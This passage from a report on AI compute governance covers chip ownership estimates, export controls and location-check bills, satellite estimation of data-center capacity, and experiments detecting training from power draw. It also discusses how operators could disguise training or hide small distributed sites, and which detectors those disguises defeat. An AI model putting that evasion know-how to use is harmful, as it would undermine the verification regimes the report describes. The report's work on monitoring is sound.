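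The biggest buyers are easier to identify. Around half of Nvidia's AI chip revenue in 2023–2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the most AI compute of any company at the end of 2025, mainly because of the chips it designs itself.

Users are harder to count than owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 (range 1.3 to 2.2 million). OpenAI's disclosure of how much electrical power its chips drew helped with this estimate. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind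 and its other businesses. Uncertainty tends to grow toward the end of the chain from factory to user, where counts would be most useful for judging who can train which models.

### How much warning each step gives

The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of how long it takes to expand the compute supply with manufacturing times from its components dataset.

| What an observer sees | Time until the chips arrive |
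|---|---|
| Plans for a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |
| Orders for machines to upgrade an existing fab | About 2 years |
| A large purchase of chips | About 6 months |
| Finished logic wafers | About 10 weeks (range 8–14) |
| Chips entering packaging | About 8 weeks (range 6–10) |

A fab upgrade takes two years, and more than half of that is waiting for ASML's machines, which take 12–18 months to deliver. Packaging capacity can grow faster. TSMC nearly doubled it during 2025, so new packaging lines probably give closer to one year's warning than four.

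Publication delays make the shortest lead times less useful than they look. TSMC reports its revenue by process generation a couple of weeks after each quarter ends. By then, a wafer finished in the middle of the quarter is about eight weeks old, and its chips are almost ready to ship. An outsider reading the accounts would therefore have perhaps two weeks' notice, compared with ten for someone inside TSMC.

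Order books are more useful. In November 2025, Nvidia's finance chief said the company could see $500 billion of revenue from its two newest generations of chips from the start of 2025 through the end of 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia has visibility into $500B in AI chip revenue through 2026*. This gave outsiders more than a year's notice of roughly how much computing power was coming, but not of who would train models with it.

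Forecasts of chip output have also been fairly accurate. In April 2025, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that companies would make 11 million H100-equivalents that year, bringing the world total to 18 million by year-end. Epoch AI later counted over 10 million made and about 20 million in total. Dean forecast a world total of 40 million by the end of 2026, which now looks somewhat low.

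Delivered chips still need to be installed. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes installation takes about three months, which would mean only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. If a buyer waits six months for delivery and three for installation, and then trains for three months, the order comes about a year before the model. A developer that trains on chips it already has doesn't need a new order, so tracking orders gives no advance warning of that model.

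### Where the count breaks down

Huawei is the largest hole in the count. Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer, is listed in Shanghai, and its annual report gives its 2025 sales as exactly 117,436 chips. Huawei is private, and estimates of its production differ widely:

| Source of estimate | Huawei AI chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 |
| Bernstein | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 |
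| Epoch AI's synthesis | About 800,000 |

The estimates may disagree partly because they count different chips. Until American controls tightened, Huawei used logic dies from TSMC and imported memory, and the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis's work because it is more detailed, and converts the total to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range is much too narrow if the Commerce Department was right. Epoch AI warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei's unit counts too literally.

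This affects the estimate for China much more than the global one. Adding Huawei's and Cambricon's chips to the models that Nvidia designed for legal sale in China gives a recorded Chinese stock of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 5–6% of the global total. Using the Commerce Department's number instead would cut the Chinese figure by about a third and the global one by less than 2%. The conversion to H100-equivalents can matter just as much. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that without exports or smuggling the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI compute as China in 2026. The range comes entirely from whether the comparison uses the 8-bit or the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

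Smuggled chips are counted in the world total but assigned to the wrong country. Epoch AI doesn't explicitly model them in its ownership data. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 60,000 to 100,000 chips, several times as many as OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4.

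Renting causes a similar error even without smuggling, because a Chinese company can legally use chips in a data center in Malaysia or Singapore. Dean estimated that China was using about 14% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The estimate assumes that Chinese users were using about half of the compute owned outside the United States and China. Recorded sales by the same date total only about half a million H100-equivalents. Dean's assumption is a guess, but if it is roughly correct, counting legal sales would have missed more than half of the compute China was using.

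Epoch AI also leaves out gaming chips, some of which are useful for small AI projects. They probably matter little to the total, because they are less suited to large training runs and almost 90% of Nvidia's recent revenue has come from data centers.

### What export controls and location checks add

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China based on the chips' performance. Nvidia responded with weaker models for the Chinese market, and the US government later banned several of those too. The rules make chips easier to count because a company that needs a license has to tell the government who the buyer is. Bans can also show up in companies' published accounts. When the government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI worked out from this figure that 600,000–700,000 chips had been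 stranded, and independent reports gave the same range.

The controls don't show what happens after a sale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that they depend on three abilities they don't themselves provide: confirming who is using the chips, noticing when a chip goes on to a third country, and stopping restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power.

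The Chip Security Act is meant to fill part of this gap. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Department a year to require that covered chips have a way to verify their location before export. It lists acceptable methods, including audits at the buyer's site, certified inventories by American companies that keep control of the chips, and "ping-based" checks, in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server.

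Chip makers would also have to report credible information that chips had been diverted, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill does not require a way to disable chips remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the law cannot be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

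If the checks worked, the government would have a much better record of where exported chips were, country by country. The record would still omit chips exported before the rule and chips made by Huawei. The public count would improve only if the Commerce Department published totals. Location checks also wouldn't show what a chip is doing. Ansari finds that hardware for metering a chip's work still needs research, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely.

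Two other bills have moved through Congress with this one. The AI Overwatch Act would require licenses for chips above one performance level, ban exports of chips above a higher level to countries of concern, and let Congress block individual licenses, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). It would probably slow China's production but could also make that production harder to estimate, because sales by foreign suppliers are among the few published clues to what Chinese fabs can make.

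As of early December 2026, none of the three bills is law, but all are close. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March, a week after prosecutors announced the indictment of a Super Micro co-founder for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips. In July, senators prepared to attach all three bills to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to include them in the final version, Eastland reports. Congress still has to pass that version, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

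The Trump administration decided around the start of 2026 to allow sales of the H200 to China, but by November Nvidia had stopped making them. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, a Commerce Department rule has, since November 19, required licenses for certain shipments to overseas data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. A data center may also need a license to start serving such a company with chips it already has. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the department require licenses for remote access itself. These measures could give the government its first systematic record of chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

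### What a known stock of chips implies about capability

A chip count gives an upper limit on the size of training runs. If all 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 had trained a single model for 90 days at 40% utilization, they would have done about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 2,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. No developer could use them all, so the limit for a single company is more informative. OpenAI's 1.7 million could have done about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time, more than five times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

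Upper limits for later years are much less precise. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that chip production would allow 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents to be dedicated to training by 2030, enough for a run of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a 50-fold range.

An upper bound on FLOP does not limit capability, because algorithmic efficiency keeps improving. It also doesn't show when a model will be trained. Epoch AI's data suggest that Nvidia sold about 370,000 A100s in the first half of 2022, enough for roughly fifteen clusters of the size that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. A perfect count that summer would have shown that somebody could train such a model, but the count would have been the same if OpenAI had decided to wait until 2024.

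## Observing data centers by satellite, permit and power supply

A chip count gives totals for companies and countries but not locations. Satellite images and building permits can often show where the chips are and roughly how much computing each site can do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the largest public effort, a database that opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites. A year later it covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI estimates that the database now includes 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. SemiAnalysis has a similar model and sells access to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

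### From cooling fans to computing capacity

Epoch AI usually learns about a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases, then looks for it in satellite images. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

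The cooling equipment is especially useful because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

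total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

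Epoch AI estimates computing capacity by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. Images rarely show what type of chip is inside, so Epoch AI usually infers this from what the owner was buying at the time, allowing the usual three months for installation. Its compute estimates therefore can't serve as an independent check on chip counts, although its power estimates can.

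Permits can help identify data center buildings that are planned but not yet built. Backup diesel generators in the United States normally need an air quality permit, and the application often includes blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Generator capacity is a fair guide to a site's peak power, though less so at the largest AI data centers, some of which have much less backup. Companies also publish power figures. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared figures from six sources, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

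Counting power equipment alone can give a misleading estimate of a site's power supply. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* relays SemiAnalysis's count of 89 gas turbines at Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Memphis, Tennessee. The turbines can generate about 2.5 gigawatts, but emissions rules will eventually limit SpaceX to running about half of that capacity. The site is also expected to draw 1.2 gigawatts from the grid, which a turbine count would leave out.

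Epoch AI's cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because operators can run the same equipment at different settings, but its results have been between 77% and 118% of reference values from other sources. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, since Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data. A further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

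Misidentifying equipment can cause much bigger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard building is difficult because it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside.

### What 100,000 H100s could train

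An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them draw about 130 megawatts. Epoch AI's allowance for networking and other equipment raises this to almost 150 megawatts of IT power. With cooling, the whole site would need 180 to 210 megawatts. Published figures for the same data center can therefore differ this much depending on whether they cover the servers, all the IT equipment or the whole site.

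The example closely resembles Colossus 1, SpaceX's earlier site in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that the site had the capacity of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Barrientos's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Build More AI Computing Power* gives its initial power capacity as about 150 megawatts.

If all the chips trained one model for 100 days at 40% utilization, they would do:

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 100 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

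This is about 16 times the estimate for GPT-4 and about a third of the figure for GPT-6 Astra. An observer who knew the chip type but had to estimate power from cooling equipment would get a range of about 2.5 to 4.9 × 10²⁶, using Epoch AI's uncertainty factor of 1.4. Training with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier developers now do, could roughly double the total.

The total shows what a data center could have run, but not what it did run or which developer used it. According to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google's 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1, which had grown to 220,000 GPUs. The buildings didn't have to change when use of this frontier-scale cluster passed from one leading developer to another. Agreements like this are often secret. Measurements of power use over time may reveal more about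 the workload than a cooling estimate.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

In an analysis published on November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the 1.11 million it estimated for Colossus 2, the world's largest data center.

The gap in power was much smaller. Horinger had 170 megawatts of IT power to Colossus 2's 946, or 18%. Colossus 2 got nearly 1,200 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, while Horinger, which uses Huawei's less efficient Ascend chips, got fewer than 500. Someone who measured the cooling correctly but assumed that both sites had the same chips would have overestimated Horinger's computing capacity relative to Colossus 2 by a factor of two and a half. By the end of November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.48 million H100-equivalents, and Horinger's capacity had fallen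 to 5.5% of that.

The power estimate for Horinger has reasonable support. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI calculated a capacity of 286 megawatts for four densely cooled buildings, one of which was not yet running. Estimates based on the substation and the backup generators were 304 and 230 megawatts. The estimate of computing capacity is less secure, because Epoch AI relied largely on Huawei's sales to infer that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. It also relied on a report that about 76% of the server racks in the area were occupied, which satellite images can't show.

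Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives dates for each stage of construction:

| Date | Stage | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins in three zones | 0 |
| June 2025 | First building running | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Second building running | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third building running | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | Fourth building running | 104,000 |
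| February 2028 (forecast) | Fifth building running | 141,000 |

Epoch AI judged that a building was running from several signs in satellite images. Colored smears over the cooling fans showed that the blades were moving when the image was captured. Water vapor above the towers and cars parked outside were further evidence.

An observer watching from the start would have had 20 months' notice of the first building, but the notice would have been vague. One of the three cleared zones never got the cooling that AI chips need, so an estimate of future AI compute based on the area of cleared land would have been too high. The images are also much easier to interpret in hindsight, and Epoch AI published its analysis 17 months after the date it gives for the first building's opening.

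The database includes a larger Chinese site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that this campus has 123,000 H100-equivalents, and says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

### How much warning construction gives

The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction. It assumes by default that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing.

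Asianet Newsable reports that, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, most developers are struggling to finish construction in 8 to 12 months, while SpaceX completed one expansion of Colossus 2 in about five and is aiming for four at another site. The first part of Colossus 2 took 91 days. Sentinel-2 passes over about every three days, so even a three-month project should appear in many images if the weather is clear. But high-resolution images are sporadic, and an observer has to know where to look. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) defines "early" detection as detection before a country gains any meaningful advantage from unauthorized work. Three months of construction followed by three months of training would leave little time to investigate, negotiate and respond.

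Old images are a problem even in the United States. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses aerial and satellite images to confirm the locations of large American data centers, and warns that some facilities may be too new to appear in the images.

Construction can also be a false sign of new computing capacity. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025 after construction had begun. A finished building may still lack chips or a grid connection. Tom's Hardware notes that photographs of SpaceX's newest buildings show rapid construction but not whether any GPUs have arrived.

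Forecasts for the largest sites should be more reliable, since they are hard to overlook and most take longer to build. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* predicted that no site would have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. At the end of November, the second-largest site, Stargate Abilene, had 1.02 million H100-equivalents, still far fewer than Colossus 2. If the prediction fails, it will probably be because someone built a rival site as fast as SpaceX does.

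### How many sites could escape notice

Nobody has a complete list of large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, with a 70% interval, of 335 to 1,325 sites worldwide with more than 10 megawatts. That range is probably too low because the underlying data missed many Chinese and company-owned facilities. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China alone had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023. The categories don't match exactly, but the Chinese figure is another reason to suspect an undercount. Between 10,000 and 30,000 sites have more than 0.1 megawatts.

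*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that work other than AI accounts for over 80% of data centers' power use. A search for hidden AI chips would therefore turn up many ordinary data centers, some of which hold classified government systems that no country would want foreigners to inspect. A steady load of 10 megawatts would stand out in a utility's records, but it could come from a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified.

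Software for searching satellite images is still unreliable. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tested how well seven general-purpose image models recognized various kinds of infrastructure. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of real examples a model finds with the share of its identifications that are correct, ranged from 0.33 to 0.51 on data centers. A model that found half of the data centers, and was right half the time when it reported one, would score 0.5. A baseline using random image features scored 0.29.

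Koopmanschap and Barten report that a classifier made specifically for data centers recognized every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all of those below. This single test is the main basis for their estimate that satellites can reliably detect a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like what hospitals and hotels use. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

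A site near the limit of detection is still large enough for a major training run. By the same calculation as before, 10,000 H100s could perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, more than was used to train GPT-4.

Koopmanschap and Barten use chip records to estimate a rough upper limit on hidden capacity. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as powerful as H100s and were all in one place, they could do more than three times as much training in 100 days as GPT-6 Astra required. This is an extreme case, because the missing chips probably have many owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think a deliberately hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to keep secret, but they can't rule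 out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

Leaks to the press can also reveal large projects. In July 2026, an anonymous source told Bloomberg that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt data center and switched on part of it, according to *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* in Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's list of the five largest sites at the end of November doesn't include it. The list ranks sites by current capacity, so this one may be missing only because most of it was not yet running.

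*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspicious sites. It also suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centers, because these buildings need many specialized components besides chips. Inspections and supplier records would help where images alone are inconclusive.

### Training across several sites

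So far, the size of a single data center has limited the size of a training run. That limit matters less if developers can combine several data centers. In one common method, each site trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites regularly merge what their copies have learned. This requires fast connections, but researchers have found ways to merge less often and send less data. Google has already trained the largest model of its first Gemini generation this way.

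In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart compare one site of 100,000 H100s with 20 sites of 5,000. Each small site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government determined to break a treaty could easily afford to split a training run this way, even if that made it 30% more expensive.

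Splitting a training run across data centers also makes visible sites harder to interpret, because an observer who knows the capacity of every site still needs to know which ones are working together. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. The total capacity that one developer controls would be more useful for tracking distributed training, but rental agreements often obscure it.

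For now, spreading computing power across small sites is more of a problem for enforcing a treaty than for following the leading companies, which have little reason to avoid large sites. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power. Spreading out also risks exposing a secret project. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a network of tens of thousands of very small installations would need technicians to visit every one, and any of those technicians might report it.

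## Experiments that tell training from other computing

Satellite images and permits can show how much computing a site has room for, but not whether the chips there are training a model. The chips' power draw is a better clue, and in 2026 several researchers tested whether measuring it can reveal training. The results were encouraging, although none of the researchers had access to a cluster anywhere near frontier size.

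### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, each chip works on its own share of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange their results so they can all make the same update. None can start the next batch until the slowest has finished, so thousands of chips calculate and then wait at the same time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on published measurements in which this cycle lasts about one second. Calculation takes up 55–80% of the cycle, and power use falls by about 30% during the exchange. If every chip at a site with 150 megawatts of IT power kept to this pattern, the load would rise and fall by about 45 megawatts roughly every second. Grid operators already treat these swings as an engineering problem.

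Inference has no shared rhythm across chips. Customers' requests arrive at random, and the software that serves them adds and removes requests at every step. Separate groups of chips also run independently, so many of their fluctuations cancel out.

The one-second rhythm is much fainter when a chip trains a model by itself, because it has no other chips to exchange results with. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm changed the draw by only a few watts. But a fast enough probe can detect another pattern in a single chip's power draw. After processing a batch, the chip rewrites the model's parameters in a step called the optimizer update, which inference doesn't include. This step mostly involves moving data to and from memory, so the chip does little arithmetic and its power dips briefly.

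### Measurements on single chips

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, looked for this pattern by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and taking 10 million readings a second. They ran 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, each for inference and three kinds of training. They also ran 25 other workloads, such as sorting, multiplying matrices and leaving the chip idle. They made ten five-second recordings of each of the 93 workloads, for a total of 930.

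Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It decides whether a recording shows AI work and, if so, whether that work is training or inference. It uses 30 features that describe the shape of the signal rather than its size, mostly how the power is distributed across frequencies. On AI models that were not in its training data, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "training". Keeping only one reading in 256 lowered the accuracy to about 95%, so a much cheaper recorder would probably work nearly as well.

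Gargiulo and Kulp measured everything on real hardware, but under narrow conditions. All of the training was fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, on a single chip. The inference runs only processed prompts and did not generate answers. Pretraining uses the same optimizer update, but it also involves communication between chips, which a single-chip setup could not include.

The experiment also covered attempts to disguise training as inference. Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 more recordings with four kinds of disguise, then tested each kind on a classifier that had learned from the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth it caught 48–88%, and an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69% on the models for which the paper reports this figure.

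Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a wider range of hardware without attaching a probe. Nvidia's chips already record their own power draw, temperature, memory use and similar quantities, and software can read these counters once a second without slowing the work. Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from about 1,400 runs on nine types of GPU, with up to eight chips working together. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate. It missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. It did almost as well on GPU types absent from its training data. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips, but only 43–87% of the hardest single-chip cases, in which the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

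Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms if training is rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 chips are training. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, one check would flag 49 of those 50 chips and 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of the alarms would be wrong. This is less of a problem in a search for a frontier training run, which should set off alarms on thousands of neighboring chips for weeks.

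### A meter on the whole building

Putting a probe on every chip would be impractical at a site with 100,000 chips, so Kimpson and colleagues studied what a single meter on a facility's power supply could detect. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated all of the power traces. Their training simulation uses published data on chips and data centers. They built the inference simulation themselves, based on how serving software works, and have not compared it with measurements.

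In each simulation, the meter recorded a site for five minutes. Small background training jobs used a tenth of the peak power, and either one large training run or inference used the other nine-tenths. To distinguish the two cases, the detector splits the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong rhythm that changes only slowly from one piece to the next.

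The detector has to follow a changing rhythm because real training runs speed up and slow down, for example when chips overheat or network links become congested. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it typically wandered by 0.4 cycles a second. The tracking method detected at least 96% even with much more wandering, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

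The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When Kimpson and colleagues averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32%, because each reading covered both the high and the low part of a typical cycle. Equipment that smooths a data center's load to protect the grid could also weaken the signal, even when the operator has nothing to hide, unless the meter is between that equipment and the chips.

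A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. With 288 five-minute periods in a day, an honest site would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined a whole day's recordings into a single test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. This test detected at least 87% of training runs within a day, even against the most effective disguises they found.

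The main result from real hardware is that, on one A100, an operator who used these disguises needed 93–267% more compute to train a model to the same loss. The model had only 30 million parameters, so the figure could be quite different at frontier scale. If it held, a hidden run would need roughly two to four times as many chip-hours as an open one. The operator would then need more chips or more time, which would give other kinds of monitoring a better chance of detecting the run.

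### What sets off false alarms

The facility meter detects a rhythm that work other than training can also have. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that resemble training but don't produce a trained model. These included a repeating calculation unrelated to AI, inference requests sent in regular bursts, and a power controller switching back and forth. Three detection rules each flagged every load in at least 97% of recordings. Some such rhythms would occur in practice. The power management of a real A100 produced its own two-to-three-second cycle whenever the load varied. Running a large set of test questions through a model in bulk might also look like training. Inspectors could keep a list of the harmless rhythms at each site, but they would need access to the hardware to compile it.

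Classifiers for single chips can also fail on ordinary work that was missing from their training data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and tested them on new recordings from an H200. One, trained to recognize disguised training, labeled every recording of prompt processing as training. The other, trained only on undisguised work, made this mistake 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of three hidden training runs. Kimpson used a much smaller model and different recording settings, which may explain part of the failure. Still, 97% accuracy on one collection of workloads is a poor guide to the error rate at a site running different ones.

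### Methods that need the operator's cooperation

False alarms are easier to handle if the operator has to declare what its chips are doing, because the monitor then only has to detect undeclared activity, not identify it as training. Kimpson tested this approach on one H200, using a model with 168 million parameters. A monitor learned the power patterns of three permitted activities (reading prompts, generating text and idling) and flagged anything that differed from them. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden within declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. However, the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate at a busy site could be much higher.

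The method depends on recordings that cover all of the permitted work and nothing else. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm during almost all of the idle time, which made the mistake obvious. If an operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were making the recordings, the monitor could miss later training without any sign that something was wrong. A company that serves many models would also have to let inspectors record far more kinds of work than Kimpson did.

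Cloud providers' records are the easiest source to use. For billing purposes, providers already log which chips a customer rents, for how long and how the chips are connected. Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring now. They would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent virtually all of their compute, but would be a much weaker check on Google, which would be reporting on itself. They can also miss the full size of a project split among several providers. Ansari also considers workload-classification software ready for use where customers cooperate, and cites a classifier that identified AI training with 95% accuracy. In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari did so two months later.

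A provider can generally trust the counters on its own machines, but an inspector cannot, because the provider's software reads them and could substitute figures from an earlier, permitted job. Signed usage reports are meant to prevent this. Each chip would sign its readings with a secret key built into the hardware, and each report would include a new number from the inspector, so that an old report could not pass as current. Rahman and Tajdari write that this would also require a way to read the counters that the operator can't tamper with, and protection for the monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write that neither the protected counters nor the firmware to authenticate them exists yet.

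Recomputation checks declared work directly by running it again. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya (2026) proposes recording the data that passes through a data center's network, then rerunning declared work to see whether the results match. The operator and the inspectors would each supply computers they trust and compare the answers. Inspectors would need to rerun only a sample of the jobs. If an operator had misdescribed 1% of its jobs and inspectors reran 500 at random, they would have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one of the misdescribed jobs. Cankaya intends the equipment to fit into existing data centers, but the paper does not test the design.

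Rerunning declared work would also make power measurements a better guide to how much computing took place. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy used per operation varied by a factor of about 25, mostly because of the number format. In the worst case, inspectors with a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chip could do in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because some formats are faster than others. If inspectors could rerun the declared work under the same conditions, and the operator accepted further restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%. But for 100,000 H100s running for 100 days, 5.9% of peak capacity is still about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the estimate for GPT-4's training run.

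| Method | What it needs from the operator | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider records | Access to records that providers already keep | Usable now |
| Classification by cloud providers | Customers who don't try to evade it | Usable now; weaker against some disguises |
| Power compared with declared work | A full declaration, and access to record each kind of work | Tested on one chip |
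| Signed usage reports | Chips with protected counters | Still needs research and development |
| Recomputing samples | Network recordings and the means to rerun the work | Design proposal |

More people are now working on these problems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research organization FAR.AI, describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. The program included recomputation and physical sensors.

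### What a correct answer is worth

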